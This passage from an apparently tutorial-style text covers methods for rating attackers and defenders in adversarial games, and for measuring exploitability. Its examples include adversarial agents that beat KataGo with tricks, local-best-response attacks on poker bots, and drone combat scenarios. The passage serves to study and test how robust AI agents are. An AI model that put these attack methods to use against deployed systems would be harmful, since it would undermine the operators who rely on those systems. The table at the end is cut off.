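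Even duplicates are harmless if the opponents are representative. If a blue system will meet twice as many attackers on route 1 as on any other route, its test pool should include them in the same proportion. Duplicates are a problem when their number reflects only how many versions someone happened to save.

A high rate of correct predictions doesn't by itself show that Elo suits the data. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), the ratings predict 90.0% of winners, but in the same games used to fit the ratings. A better check is to fit the ratings on some pairings and predict the results of others, as Bertrand and colleagues did.

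Ratings from different tables aren't comparable either. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which compares language models at board games, centres the ratings at 1500 within each group of players. A rating of 1600 therefore means 100 points above that group's average, however strong the group is.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* to stop duplicates from affecting the ratings. It uses the log-odds of winning as payoffs and, like Nash clustering, finds the maximum-entropy equilibrium. An agent's rating is its average payoff against opponents drawn from that equilibrium.

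In the duplicate example the log-odds would be infinite, so we score a win as +1 and a loss as −1. The equilibrium gives rock and paper a probability of 1/3 each and splits the remaining 1/3 between the two scissors agents. Rock loses to paper, which has weight 1/3, and beats the scissors agents, which have a combined weight of 1/3, so its rating is 0. The other ratings are also 0. If a third scissors agent were added, the three would split the same 1/3, and the other probabilities and all the ratings would stay the same.

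The method also works for a table of red agents against blue ones. In the padded pool of the three-route game, the two defenders on route 1 share a probability of 1/3, and all three attackers return to an average of 0.60.

Nash averaging can be very sensitive to a single close pairing. In one example from Balduzzi and colleagues, agent 1 beats agent 2 about 82% of the time, agent 2 beats agent 3 equally often, and agents 1 and 3 are almost exactly even. If agent 3 has a tiny advantage over agent 1, the results form a cycle and all three ratings are 0. If agent 1 has the tiny advantage, it beats both of the others and the equilibrium consists of agent 1 alone, so only results against agent 1 affect the ratings. Agent 2's rating drops to −1.5, the log-odds of an 18% win rate, while agent 3's stays near 0, so agent 3 ranks above agent 2 despite losing to it about 82% of the time.

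A tester could not realistically run enough games to learn which of the two has the advantage. A tester who uses Nash averaging should therefore simulate many tables that are consistent with the measured results, recompute the ratings for each table, and report how much the ratings vary.

The equilibrium also gives no weight to many opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues reanalysed published scores of 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games. Under Nash averaging, the human tied for first because the method put its weight on games that were hard for the leading agents. Lanctot and colleagues object that this can leave agents rated on a handful of tasks despite plenty of other data, and that the ratings depend heavily on which agents are included. For a red team, results against most of the blue systems in the pool could have no effect on the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge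 that a tester may have good reasons to prefer other weights.

### α-Rank

Nash averaging is defined only for two-player zero-sum games. With more players, or with payoffs that aren't exact opposites, a game can have many equilibria that give different ratings, and finding even one is computationally intractable in general. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) ranks agents by simulating evolution instead.

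To rank agents that play each other, the method imagines a population of m individuals who all use the same agent. From time to time, one individual switches to a different agent, chosen at random. The newcomer either spreads through the whole population or dies out before the next switch. If its payoff exceeds the current agent's by Δ, it takes over with probability

(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

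or 1/m if the payoffs are equal. The constant α sets how strongly evolution favours the better agent. If α is large, a better newcomer almost always takes over and a worse one almost never does. An agent's score is the share of time that the population spends using it in the long run.

In rock-paper-scissors, the population spends a third of its time on each agent. But duplicates can still change the ranking, and adding a second scissors agent again moves rock above paper. When α is large, only paper can replace rock, but either scissors agent can replace paper, so the population leaves paper twice as fast as it leaves rock. Only rock can replace a scissors agent, apart from occasional swaps between the two copies. The population therefore spends 40% of its time on rock and 20% on each of the other three agents.

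For an attack-and-defence test, α-Rank uses one population for red and one for blue, so the tester doesn't have to combine red and blue agents into pairs. In the three-route game, each state of the simulation consists of the route red attacks and the route blue covers. If blue covers the attacked route, red can improve by switching to either of the other two, but otherwise the only improvement is for blue to switch to the attacked route. The populations therefore spend a third of their time with the attacked route covered, and attacks succeed at an average rate of 0.60.

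A large α makes the scores sensitive to noise, because a difference of 0.01 in payoff then counts as much as a difference of 1. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculate how many games are enough to get every comparison right. Suppose there are 20 agents, payoffs run from −1 to 1, and any two agents' payoffs against the same opponent differ by at least 0.1. Their bound is then about 8,300 games per cell for 95% confidence. The bound is cautious, so fewer games may be enough, but it is more than 20 times the 385 games that give a five-point margin of error.

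Rowland and colleagues also describe a procedure that needs fewer games because it keeps playing only those pairings whose comparisons are still unclear. It assumes that no two agents have exactly equal payoffs against the same opponent. An exact copy of an agent violates this assumption, and the procedure may then never stop. A tester should remove known copies first or limit the number of games.

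### Voting

Lanctot and colleagues treat ranking as an election. Each task or game provides a vote, which is a ranking of the agents, and a voting rule combines the votes. Because the rule uses only the order of the agents in each vote, a tester can combine scenarios that measure success in different units, such as minutes of undetected flight and number of targets hit, without deciding how many minutes a target is worth.

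Some rules always choose a *Condorcet winner*, an agent that beats each of the others in a majority of events, when there is one. In an example with five sporting events, agent C beats both of its rivals in this way. Rules that award points for each placing instead leave C tied with agent A, which wins fewer of its pairings but has a better record in some of them. Elo also rates the two equally. No deterministic rule can both always choose a Condorcet winner and ensure that an agent that wins in two separate sets of events also wins when they are combined.

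The rule that Lanctot and colleagues favour, *maximal lotteries*, satisfies both conditions by returning probabilities. For each pair of agents, it counts how many more voters prefer one than prefer the other. It then chooses agents with probabilities that no other set of probabilities would beat on average votes. These probabilities are an equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are the vote margins. Repeating the process on the remaining agents, as in Nash clustering, gives a full ranking. In the duplicate example, rock and paper each get 1/3, and the two scissors agents share the other 1/3. If each game counts as a vote, every pairing must be played equally often, because playing a pairing more often increases its margin.

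Maximal lotteries protect against copies of the agents being ranked, but not against copies of the voters. In the three-route game, suppose each defender votes by ranking the three attackers by how much each gains against it. With one defender per route, the attackers tie. Adding a second defender on route 1 adds a vote against the attacker on that route, which drops to last place. Lanctot and colleagues deliberately let copied voters count, because this lets an evaluator give important tasks more weight, but a tester still has to decide which blue systems should count as voters.

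Voting on tasks also discards the size of each difference. An attacker that gains 0.01 more than another against most defenders beats it, even if it gains far less against the remaining ones. This is a serious drawback in a test meant to find a system's worst weakness.

Guarantees about copies assume that all the votes have been collected. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) examines how well agents can be ranked from a limited number of comparisons. It added eight copies to a simulated set of eight agents and measured how well various methods ranked the original eight. The errors generally increased.

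*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) introduces NashEval, which learns a separate equilibrium over the agents for each context instead of producing one ranking for all contexts. In a combat simulation, for example, the best attacker might depend on the terrain or weather. Each context usually has results for only a few of the agents, so the method must infer the rest.

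### Deviation ratings

In some tests, copies can distort the ratings and the two sides' payoffs aren't opposites. Blue may lose points for an unsafe act that gains red nothing, or several red agents with different aims may attack at once. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for such games that copies can't affect, and describes it as the first that works for any number of players and any payoffs.

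The input is a table of every player's payoff for every combination of strategies. An imaginary referee draws one of these combinations at random and tells each player what to play. The referee's probabilities form a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player would gain on average by ignoring the referee and always playing the same strategy. A strategy's rating is how much its player would gain on average by always playing it instead of following the referee. At such an equilibrium, every rating is zero or less.

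Most games have many of these equilibria. The method chooses the probabilities that make the largest such gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the strategies that reach it, and repeats the step for the others. Each step is a linear program that standard software solves efficiently, and the final ratings are unique. Copying a strategy only repeats an existing condition, so no rating changes.

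In a two-player zero-sum game, the ratings equal the Nash averaging ratings minus the game value, so they are all zero in the duplicate example. Like Nash averaging ratings, they can therefore jump when the advantage in a close pairing switches from one agent to the other.

Marris and colleagues tested deviation ratings on a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose points if they make the same choice. They could make a plain average rank rock, paper or scissors first by changing how many strategies of each kind were in the population. The deviation ratings remained equal throughout.

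They also applied it to language models' scores on 18 tasks. In their three-player game, two players each pick a model and the third picks a task that separates the two models. Four models tied for first place, each with different strengths. Such ties are typical of methods based on equilibria. A tie may describe the results accurately, but it doesn't help a tester who has to choose one agent.

The main practical obstacle is the size of the table. With four players and 20 strategies each, there are 160,000 combinations. At 385 games per combination, the test would take about 62 million games.

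### Attacks missing from the table

All of these methods can rank only the agents in their table. Resistance to copies protects the ratings when somebody adds an agent like those already there, but it doesn't help when an important agent is missing. If nobody trains a scissors agent, every method in this section ranks paper first because it beats rock.

*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) rates game-playing programs against a frozen pool of opponents. A program earns a gold medal for the highest rating, but the paper states that the medal doesn't establish optimal play. The AI agents that developed the programs also received results against the whole pool while improving them, so the ratings don't measure performance against unseen opponents.

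The agent missing from a red team's table may be the one that matters most. In the three-route game, if every red agent in the table attacks route 1 or route 2, the best of them succeeds against the blue system under test with probability 0.62. An attack on route 3 would succeed with probability 0.74, but the table would not show this, even if the tester added any number of similar attackers and used a rating that ignores copies.

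## Exploitability: what the best possible attacker would gain

Exploitability is the amount by which a best response's gain exceeds the game value. Unlike the ratings in the previous section, it doesn't depend on which agents are in the table, because a best response is the best opponent that the rules of the game allow, whether or not anyone has built it. Blue's exploitability in the three-route game is 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.14. A tester who could compute exploitability for a real system would not need a learned red team. Testers can compute it exactly only for fairly small games and a few larger ones with a convenient structure, but results from those games show how far other measures can mislead.

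### One side or both sides

Likewise, an attacker's exploitability is the game value minus the least it can gain against any defender. The attacker who splits evenly between routes 1 and 2 gains only 0.50 against a defender who always covers one of them, so its exploitability is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. *NashConv* is the sum of the two sides' exploitabilities, which here is 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.24. It is zero only if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. The game value cancels out of the sum, leaving 0.74 − 0.50, so researchers can compute NashConv without knowing the game value.

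Papers disagree about which of these numbers to call exploitability. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define it for a single player, as above, and so does *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018). Rudolph and colleagues divide NashConv by two, and *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) divides it by the number of players, which is the same in a two-player game. The same pair of policies, with a NashConv of 0.24, could therefore have a published exploitability of 0.14 or 0.12. All three numbers also depend on the payoff scale, and would double if a failed attack scored −1 instead of 0.

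The halved figure makes sense in poker, where each agent plays in both positions and the figure is an average over the two. In an attack-and-defence test, blue only ever defends, so the average also includes red's exploitability. If red switched to attacking route 3 every time, its exploitability would rise to 0.40 and the halved figure would go from 0.12 to 0.27, even though blue had not changed. A tester should ask for blue's figure alone. If only the halved figure is available, doubling it gives an upper limit on blue's exploitability, because red's exploitability can't be negative.

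Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, divide the total differently between the players. They measure how much each player could gain over its score in the current pairing by changing its policy. Red scores 0.53 against blue and could score 0.74, a gain of 0.21. Blue could hold red to 0.50 instead of 0.53, a gain of 0.03. The sum is again 0.24, but red's part is now the best-response gap. A paper that lists the two gains separately therefore gives testers this gap, which an ordinary red-team result leaves out.

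### A check that needs only the game value

An attacker who plays an equilibrium policy gains at least the game value against any defender, so a best response does too. The game value here is 0.60 and Red scored 0.53, so Red falls at least 0.07 short of a best response.

Passing the check doesn't prove that an attacker is playing as well as it could. An attacker who always takes route 2 scores 0.62 and passes, although it misses a possible gain of 0.12. To show a failure, the result has to be below the game value by more than its margin of error. With 385 engagements, a measured 0.53 has a 95% interval from about 0.48 to 0.58, so the attacker fails. With 100 engagements, the interval reaches 0.63, and the tester can't tell whether the attacker fails.

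If the game is symmetric, nobody has to compute its value. A copy of blue scores exactly half against blue if the two take turns at any advantage, such as moving first, so a best response must score at least half. The old Go attacker never beat the defended version of KataGo, so its score was enough to show, before anyone retrained it, that it was not a best response.

In an asymmetric game, an attacker can win most of its games and still do worse than it would with an equilibrium strategy. Rudolph and colleagues computed the value of a small board game called Abrupt Dark Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a 3×3 board without seeing each other's pieces. At equilibrium, the player who moves first averages 0.384 on a scale from −1 to 1. The game has no draws, so this means winning 69% of the time. If an attacker moves first and wins only 65% of its games, a better one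 must exist. In the version where a player who hits an occupied cell may try again, the value is 1, so a best response that moves first never loses.

The game value is unknown for most combat simulations, but a lower limit on it can be enough to show that a red team could do better. Suppose that red has ten drones, blue has six interceptors that can each stop one drone, and every drone that blue doesn't stop gets through. Red can get at least four through by launching all ten, whatever blue does. The game value is therefore at least four, and a learned red team that averages three is not a best response.

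### Working back through the game tree

To compute a best response exactly, the tester holds blue's policy fixed and works backwards from the possible endings of the game. Red takes the option with the highest value at each of its decisions. But red can't always tell which situation it is in. Situations that look the same to a player form an *information set*, and the player has to act the same way in all of them.

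Suppose that before choosing a route, red gets a sensor report on whether blue is covering route 1. The report is right 90% of the time. Blue covers the routes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as before. Red has two information sets, one for each report, and each contains three possible situations. The table gives the joint probability of each situation and report, and what each attack contributes to red's average payoff.

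| Report on route 1 | Blue covers 1 | Blue covers 2 | Blue covers 3 | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.140 | 0.446 | 0.458 |
| Clear | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.300 | 0.174 | 0.282 |

The entry 0.300, for example, is 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.8 × (0.27 + 0.09). The best response is to attack route 3 if the sensor reports that route 1 is covered, and route 1 if the sensor reports that it is clear. This gains 0.458 + 0.300 = 0.758, slightly more than the 0.74 that red could gain without a sensor. A program that picked the best attack separately in each of the six situations would always choose an uncovered route and return 0.80. This overstates blue's exploitability because it assumes that red can see what blue is doing.

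A longer game uses the same calculation with more steps. Johanson and colleagues describe it as walking through the tree of everything the attacker can observe. On the way down, the program multiplies the probabilities of the defender's actions and of chance events. At each ending, it weights the payoff of every situation the attacker might be in by the probability of reaching it, and adds these up. On the way back, it adds the values of branches that the defender or chance controls, and keeps the highest value wherever the attacker chooses. This is far quicker than trying every policy, because the program settles each decision separately. For an attacker with 30 two-way decisions, it settles 30 decisions instead of trying over a billion pure strategies.

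The program needs the defender's action probabilities in every situation the attacker could bring about, including ones that never came up in testing. A tester who can only watch the system act would have to estimate them. The policy must also be the one blue will use when deployed. If blue chooses at random during training but always takes its most probable action once deployed, it covers route 1 every time, and its exploitability rises from 0.14 to 0.20.

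### How large a game can be

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. At three billion states per second, visiting each once would take ten years. Johanson and colleagues reduced the work to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72. Their largest saving came from grouping states by what both players can see. The defender's actions can't depend on cards it doesn't see, so one query of its policy covers up to 1,326 hands the attacker might hold. They also treated hands as the same if they differ only in interchangeable suits, which made the tree 21.5 times smaller.

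They then computed the exploitability of programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game. A program that folds every hand loses 750. A best response wins 300 from the top-ranked Rockhopper, 135 from Hyperborean.IRO and 399 from PULPO. Yet the three looked almost equally strong in head-to-head play, where Hyperborean.IRO lost only 3 to Rockhopper and PULPO lost 9.

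Computing exploitability is infeasible in much bigger games. Timbers and colleagues estimate that no-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. "Depth-Limited Solving" measured exploitability in a shortened version that ends after the second round of betting. In a combat simulation, positions and sensor readings vary continuously, so the number of possible histories is effectively unlimited.

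A tester might therefore simplify the simulation and compute exploitability there, but the result may not hold in the full simulation. Poker researchers had long built their programs by solving a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical. When Johanson and colleagues tracked two such programs during solving, exploitability in the simplified game kept falling. In the full game, it fell at first and then slowly rose as the programs adapted to details of the simplification.

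Some long games can be simplified without any error. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) replaces each decision in small card games with a walk across a grid. To play a card, a player must reach that card's square before time runs out, or forfeit. The players neither see nor affect each other while they walk. A policy for the long game therefore reduces to the probabilities of ending on each square. These probabilities form an ordinary policy for the card game, and that policy's exploitability is easy to compute.

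Exact measurement revealed two training failures in these games. When the squares were 20 steps away, agents that trained by playing each other at the card game Goofspiel learned essentially nothing because they never reached them. Starting episodes from positions in recorded games solved that problem. But in a game built to show the risk, starting every episode this way gave the agents false beliefs about what the opponent had done earlier, and exploitability stayed above 0.7, whereas ordinary training brought it close to zero. Training on a mixture of full and partial episodes, labelled so the agent knew which kind it was in, largely removed the error. Testers who train attackers from saved mid-engagement positions run the same risk, but they probably can't measure it as exactly, because in most simulated combat the two sides affect each other while they manoeuvre.

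### Comparing training methods

Rudolph and colleagues used exact exploitability to partly settle which training methods produce robust players. Many researchers believed that standard reinforcement learning fails in games with hidden information because two agents that train against each other can cycle through strategies, so they had developed special methods from game theory. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the standard methods had simply been badly tuned.

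To find out, they wrote fast best-response programs for five games: a version of Liar's Dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players don't see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million information states (the situations a player can tell apart). Computing exploitability once takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware. The programs save memory by storing each player's sequences of observations and actions instead of the whole game tree. For the four board games, they also split the work among processors after the first two moves.

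The researchers compared seven training methods. Three were generic policy-gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD), standard forms of reinforcement learning that limit the size of each change to the policy and keep some randomness in it. Three were built on game-theoretic algorithms: NFSP trains against an average of past opponents, PSRO trains against a growing population, and ESCHER adjusts each decision by how much better the alternatives would have done. The seventh, R-NaD, is a specialized policy-gradient method. For each method and game, the researchers tried 50 random settings, with three runs of 10 million steps per setting. They then ran the best five settings ten more times each, so that a lucky run could not decide the result. They did 7,000 runs in all.

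None of the four specialized methods outperformed the generic ones. ESCHER did badly in every game, and PSRO in most. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes matched or came close to the generic methods.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim that this proves their hypothesis. They tested only five games, four of them much alike. They included one method from each game-theoretic family, although dozens of variants exist. Settings outside the range they searched may work better, and longer runs might change the ranking, since preliminary experiments suggested that all the methods were still improving after 10 million steps. They also acknowledge that they tuned methods they expected to lose, and they published every result so that others could check. They trained both sides together, so the study gives only indirect evidence about how best to train an attacker against a frozen blue.

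They also explain why earlier comparisons had not settled the question. Few researchers had programs for computing exploitability in large games, so most used either very small games or head-to-head results. Small games reward precise play in a few recurring situations, while large games require reasonable play in millions of unfamiliar ones. Head-to-head results are hard to interpret when strategies beat each other in cycles, and different papers used different opponents. Cycles also make tuning harder, because a setting that improves results against one opponent may worsen them against another. In their own experiment, however, head-to-head play and exploitability gave similar rankings, so those results don't support their argument against head-to-head comparisons.

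Fan and Farina used three of the five games in 2026. They changed how PPO estimates the value of an action, averaging over the actions players might take later instead of relying on the ones they took. In all three games, exploitability was more than 15% lower than with any of the tuned alternatives. They also tested the method by head-to-head play in two games that were too large to compute exploitability exactly. In no-limit hold'em, their agent beat a strong program called Slumbot by 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands. That result doesn't measure how much a best response would win against the agent.

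Computing exact exploitability can also reveal a weakness nobody was looking for. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write game-playing programs, chose among them by their results in play, and computed exploitability only afterwards. Adding a component that inferred an opponent's hidden cards or dice from the opponent's actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice, probably because a worst-case opponent can choose actions that mislead the inference. A blue system that infers an attacker's intentions from its movements could have the same weakness, and a test in which red never tries to deceive it would not reveal this.

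### What exploitability leaves out

In some games, a strong player and a hopeless one can be equally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues describe a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play. If the program always answers the same moves in the same way, an opponent who knows the line wins every game. The program is then exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to find a win, which would distinguish the two programs.

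Random starting conditions make the measure less extreme. If blue always loses from 5% of starting positions and never loses from the others, a best response gains 0.05. This average is low even though blue fails every time one of the losing positions comes up, so a tester should also report the worst case for each type of start.

Exploitability measures how bad the worst case is, not how likely it is. A best-response calculation uses blue's entire policy, which a real enemy may not know. The least exploitable program that Johanson and colleagues tested loses 135 thousandths of a big blind per game in the worst case, over 2.5 times what a strong professional aims to win. They thought an opponent was unlikely to win that much without already knowing the whole strategy. PULPO, one of the most exploitable programs, won the part of the 2010 competition that rewarded total winnings.

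How much exploitability matters depends on how much an attacker can learn about the system. An attacker who meets it only twice may never find its worst weakness, but one who captures a copy can train against it for as long as they like. Some evidence suggests that exploitability also indicates how a system will do against ordinary opponents. Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games, players with low exploitability tend to win reliably in practice.

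A policy with zero exploitability is guaranteed to secure the game value against every opponent only in two-player zero-sum games. When two drones meet head-on, for example, both want to pass safely. If both swerve to their own right, or both to their own left, neither can gain by changing alone, so NashConv is zero. But a drone that always swerves right will collide with one that always swerves left, even though each policy comes from a pair with zero NashConv.

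Red's best response also may not be the attack that hurts blue most. If blue loses points for firing on a civilian vehicle and red gains nothing from it, an attacker that maximizes its own payoff has no reason to provoke the mistake. If a tester sets red's payoff to the negative of blue's, red's best response again shows the largest loss any attacker could inflict on blue, though it represents an enemy who cares only about harming blue.

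With several attackers, NashConv measures only what each could gain by changing its policy alone, but two attackers might gain much more by changing together. To account for this, the tester can treat them as one player with a shared payoff. If they can't communicate during the engagement, the calculation must not let one act on what only the other has seen, or it will overstate blue's exploitability, as happened in the sensor example.

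## Training an attacker against the frozen system

Simulated combat is almost always too large for an exact best-response calculation, so a tester can instead train an attacker against the system and measure how much it gains. This attacker is an *approximate best response*. Its true average gain can fall short of an exact best response's gain but never exceed it. A successful attacker can therefore prove that the system is exploitable, but the system may still be exploitable if the attacker fails.

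### The procedure

The tester first freezes blue, the system under test. Blue stops learning, and everything else that affects its choices also stays fixed, such as how far it searches ahead and whether it picks actions at random. Blue can still react to what happens in an engagement, but always by the same rules. It is then part of the attacker's environment, and the game becomes a one-player learning problem. Timbers and colleagues note that the optimal policy in that problem is the best response to blue. In the three-route game, the attacker only has to find the highest of three fixed success rates, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.74. Blue doesn't move to cover route 3 once the attacker starts using it, so training can't cycle.

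The tester then chooses the attacker's objective. Ideally this is the payoff being tested, but an attacker that rarely succeeds gets little feedback from it. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play the fighting game *Street Fighter II* and found that they couldn't learn effectively from wins and losses alone. He therefore also rewarded them for damage, and by default a point dealt counted three times as much as a point received. Before the bonus for winning or the penalty for losing is added, an attacker that loses two points of health for every point it takes from its opponent still earns a positive reward. A substitute objective may be necessary for training, but the tester should score the finished attacker on the original payoff.

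The attacker should observe only what a real enemy could. If it can see blue's hidden position, the test overstates blue's weakness, as in the sensor example. The tester also has to decide which actions the attacker can take. Allowing too few can hide a serious weakness, as a poker case below shows.

Evaluators also choose how much access the attacker has to blue's internals. Ding's attackers saw only the game's screen and learned by playing. Wang and colleagues gave their Go attackers *grey-box* access, meaning they could run KataGo's neural network on any position and see its output but could not read the numbers inside it. Anyone with a copy of a system has at least this much access.

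Grey-box access lets an attacker plan ahead using blue's responses, and its success can depend heavily on how accurately it simulates them. Wang and colleagues trained one attacker against KataGo without search, then tested it against a version that examined eight positions per move. The attacker won 88% of games when its planning included this search and 15% when its planning left the search out.

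An exploit found with access to the frozen system can also work for opponents who lack that access. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the main exploit by studying the attacker's games. He then played without computer help and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by other people.

A new attacker loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues used a *curriculum*. Their attacker first faced an early version of KataGo that did not search. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version, and after reaching the final version it faced increasing amounts of search. The last stage has to use the system under test, because weaknesses differ between versions. The attackers that beat the early and final versions each did poorly against the other version.

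Finally, the tester evaluates the attacker on fresh episodes. Training usually produces many saved versions of the attacker, and the best version's record is probably due in part to luck. If 20 versions each win half their games in the long run, and the tester plays 50 games with each, the best record among them will be about 63% wins on average. Wang and colleagues compared saved versions over 50 games each, then played more than 1,000 games with the strongest.

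### Why the gain is a lower bound

If u(r, b) is the average payoff of attacker r against blue's policy b, then for any attacker that the tester finds,

u(r, b) ≤ maximum of u(r′, b) over all possible attackers r′

The right-hand side is the best response's gain. Subtracting the game value from both sides gives a lower bound on blue's exploitability. In the three-route game, an attacker who always takes route 2 gains 0.62, which shows that blue's exploitability is at least 0.02, though the true figure is 0.14. The attacker who gains 0.53 gives no useful bound, because that gain is below the game value.

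The inequality holds for any attacker, however the tester found it, as long as it follows the rules and acts only on what it is allowed to observe. It applies to the true average payoff, which a limited number of games can only estimate, so the tester should use the lower end of the confidence interval.

Success therefore means scoring above the game value. If blue is one of two evenly matched sides, the value is one half. In an asymmetric test with an unknown value, a high win rate for the attacker shows how blue can lose, but any defender might lose as often in that position. In the three-route game, for example, an attacker can win 60% of the time even against a perfect defender.

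Wang and colleagues tried to break KataGo's defence before Tseng and colleagues did, and their result is borderline. They retrained their attacker against a defended version, and it won 47% of 400 games. A copy of KataGo would win half, so the win rate alone doesn't prove that the defended version is exploitable. But the attacker still won by the same kind of trick, which is evidence of a weakness.

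A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early, so the game ended while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers patched the program so that it would not pass when passing could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. This shows with 95% confidence that the attacker wins less than 0.3% of games against that version, but the limit doesn't apply to other attackers. The researchers trained another attacker against the patched program, which still played without search, and it won all 1,048 of its games with a different trick.

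### Local best response

The attacker doesn't have to be a neural network. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced *local best response*, an attacker that needs no training. It plays ordinary hands of no-limit hold'em against a frozen program and chooses each action with a short calculation.

The attacker first works out how likely the program is to hold each pair of cards. At the start of a hand, all pairs that don't include the attacker's own cards are equally likely. Whenever the program acts, the attacker looks up how probable that action would have been with each pair. It multiplies each pair's probability by this number and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the probabilities are exact because the attacker can query the program's policy.

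The attacker then compares its options on the assumption that nobody bets again after its next action. Folding is worth 0. If the pot holds P chips, staying in costs c chips, and the attacker has the better hand at the end with probability w, calling is worth

wP − (1 − w)c

Betting a further a chips may make the program fold, which happens with probability f. A program that stays in probably has a good hand, so the attacker recalculates its chance of winning as w′. The bet is worth

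fP + (1 − f) × [w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)]

If the pot holds 10 chips and the attacker can check for free and win half the time, checking is worth 5 chips. If a bet of 10 chips makes the program fold 60% of the time, and the attacker wins 35% of the remaining hands, betting is worth 6 + 0.4 × (7 − 6.5) = 6.2 chips, so the attacker bets.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including those that came second and third in 2016. In each match among that year's top three, the winner gained less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Yet they found with 97.5% confidence that each of the four programs could lose more than 3,180 thousandths per hand, over four times what it would lose by folding every hand.

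Slumbot, the 2016 runner-up, had beaten third-placed Act1 head to head, but the attacker won less from Act1 than from Slumbot. The results show that Slumbot can lose at least about 3,900 and Act1 at least about 3,180. Because these are lower bounds, a better attacker might win more from Act1 than from Slumbot, so the results don't establish Lisý and Bowling's claim that Act1 is the least exploitable program in the experiments.

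The attacker's weakness is that it looks only one action ahead. Against Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's entry from 2013, it won 1,048 thousandths per hand when it could only fold or call. It won only 619 when it could also choose from 56 bet sizes. A true best response can't do worse with more options, because it can ignore them. This attacker bet heavily in the early rounds, before it had learned much about the program's cards, or made the program fold while the pot was still small. When the researchers made it wait until the last two rounds to bet, it won 5,062.

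In another experiment, the attacker missed a weakness. Lisý and Bowling built a program that told every hand apart but considered only a few bet sizes. When they limited the attacker to the same sizes, it lost 536 thousandths per hand, although an exact best response under the same limit would have won 90. When they let the attacker use all 56 sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. A tester who stopped after the first run would have seen the program comfortably beat its attacker. The same could happen in a combat simulation if the attacker can use only the manoeuvres that blue's designers planned for.

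### Learning to search

Local best response works only in poker, because it assumes that there will be no further betting in the hand. In "Approximate Exploitability", Timbers and colleagues replaced that assumption with a neural network trained on the attacker's own games against the frozen opponent. The network estimates how well a situation will turn out and which actions are worth considering.

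At each decision, the attacker simulates continuations of the game, 800 of them in the poker and dice experiments. Each simulation first draws the opponent's hidden information at random, using the exact probabilities from Bayes' rule. It then follows promising actions for the attacker and uses the frozen policy for the opponent. When it reaches a situation the search has not explored, the network estimates the outcome. The attacker updates its average result for each action along the path, so later simulations concentrate on actions that have done well. After the last simulation, it chooses an action according to how often it has tried each one. The network trains on these choices and on the final results of the games, which improves later searches.

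The attacker draws hidden information at random because using the true values would let it plan with knowledge that no real player has. To do this, it must be able to list every hidden situation and its probability, which is possible for poker hands but not for the continuous positions and sensor states of most combat simulations. In those simulations, the attacker needs an approximation or a memory of what it has observed.

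Timbers and colleagues first checked the method in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, two games small enough to calculate NashConv exactly. They attacked one player that chose actions uniformly at random and another trained by standard reinforcement learning. The percentages are the share of the exact NashConv that the attackers found.

| Game | Frozen opponent | Attacker with a table | Attacker with a neural network |
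|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| Liar's Dice | Learned | – | 96.8% |
| Leduc poker | Random | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Leduc poker | Learned | – | 93.3% |

The lowest result, 86%, came from an attacker that used a neural network. An attacker that stored a separate value for each situation in a table scored close to 100% against the same opponent, so most of the shortfall came from the network's approximations.

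These targets were easy, since the learned players were even more exploitable than the random ones. An attacker that finds 93% of a huge weakness may still miss a small or well-hidden one. The method also wastes time when an exact calculation is possible. In Leduc poker, the exact calculation took 30 microseconds and the trained attack took 150 seconds.

In Leduc poker, an attacker trained specifically against the learned agent won 93% of the available reward, while a near-equilibrium player won only 30% from the same agent.

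### What each method misses

Timbers and colleagues also compared learned search with local best response in Texas hold'em. They chose three simple policies whose exact values they could calculate. The table gives these values in big blinds.

| Frozen policy | Exact value | Found by learned search | Found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
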